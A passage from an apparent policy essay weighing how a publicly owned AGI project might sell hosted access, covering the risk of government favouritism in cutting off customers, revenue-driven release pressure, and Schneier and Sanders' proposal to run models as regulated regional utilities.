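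Hosted access does much less to prevent concentrated power, because whoever controls the service can cut people off. This worry is plausible. Altman generally thinks an elected government should have authority over private companies, but in March 2026 he said the government's dispute with Anthropic set "an extremely scary precedent", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). An administration that controlled the only AGI could put far more pressure on companies it disliked. Congress could let the project cut off customers only for reasons listed in a statute, such as misuse, and give those customers a quick appeal to a court. This would help against ordinary favoritism, but it might not stop a government that was willing to ignore the courts.

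Selling access would also bring back some of the pressure that public ownership was supposed to remove. If the project depended on subscription revenue, its managers would have an incentive to release new models quickly. That incentive would be weaker if the revenue went to the Treasury and Congress funded the research separately.

Schneier and Sanders suggest that public laboratories develop the models and separate organisations run them like water or electricity utilities, with regulated prices. The people deciding whether a model was ready would then be further removed from customers' money. But Schneier and Sanders want these utilities to have local or regional owners, and each utility would need a copy of the weights to run the model independently. A single national operator would be easier to secure, but also easier for a president to control.
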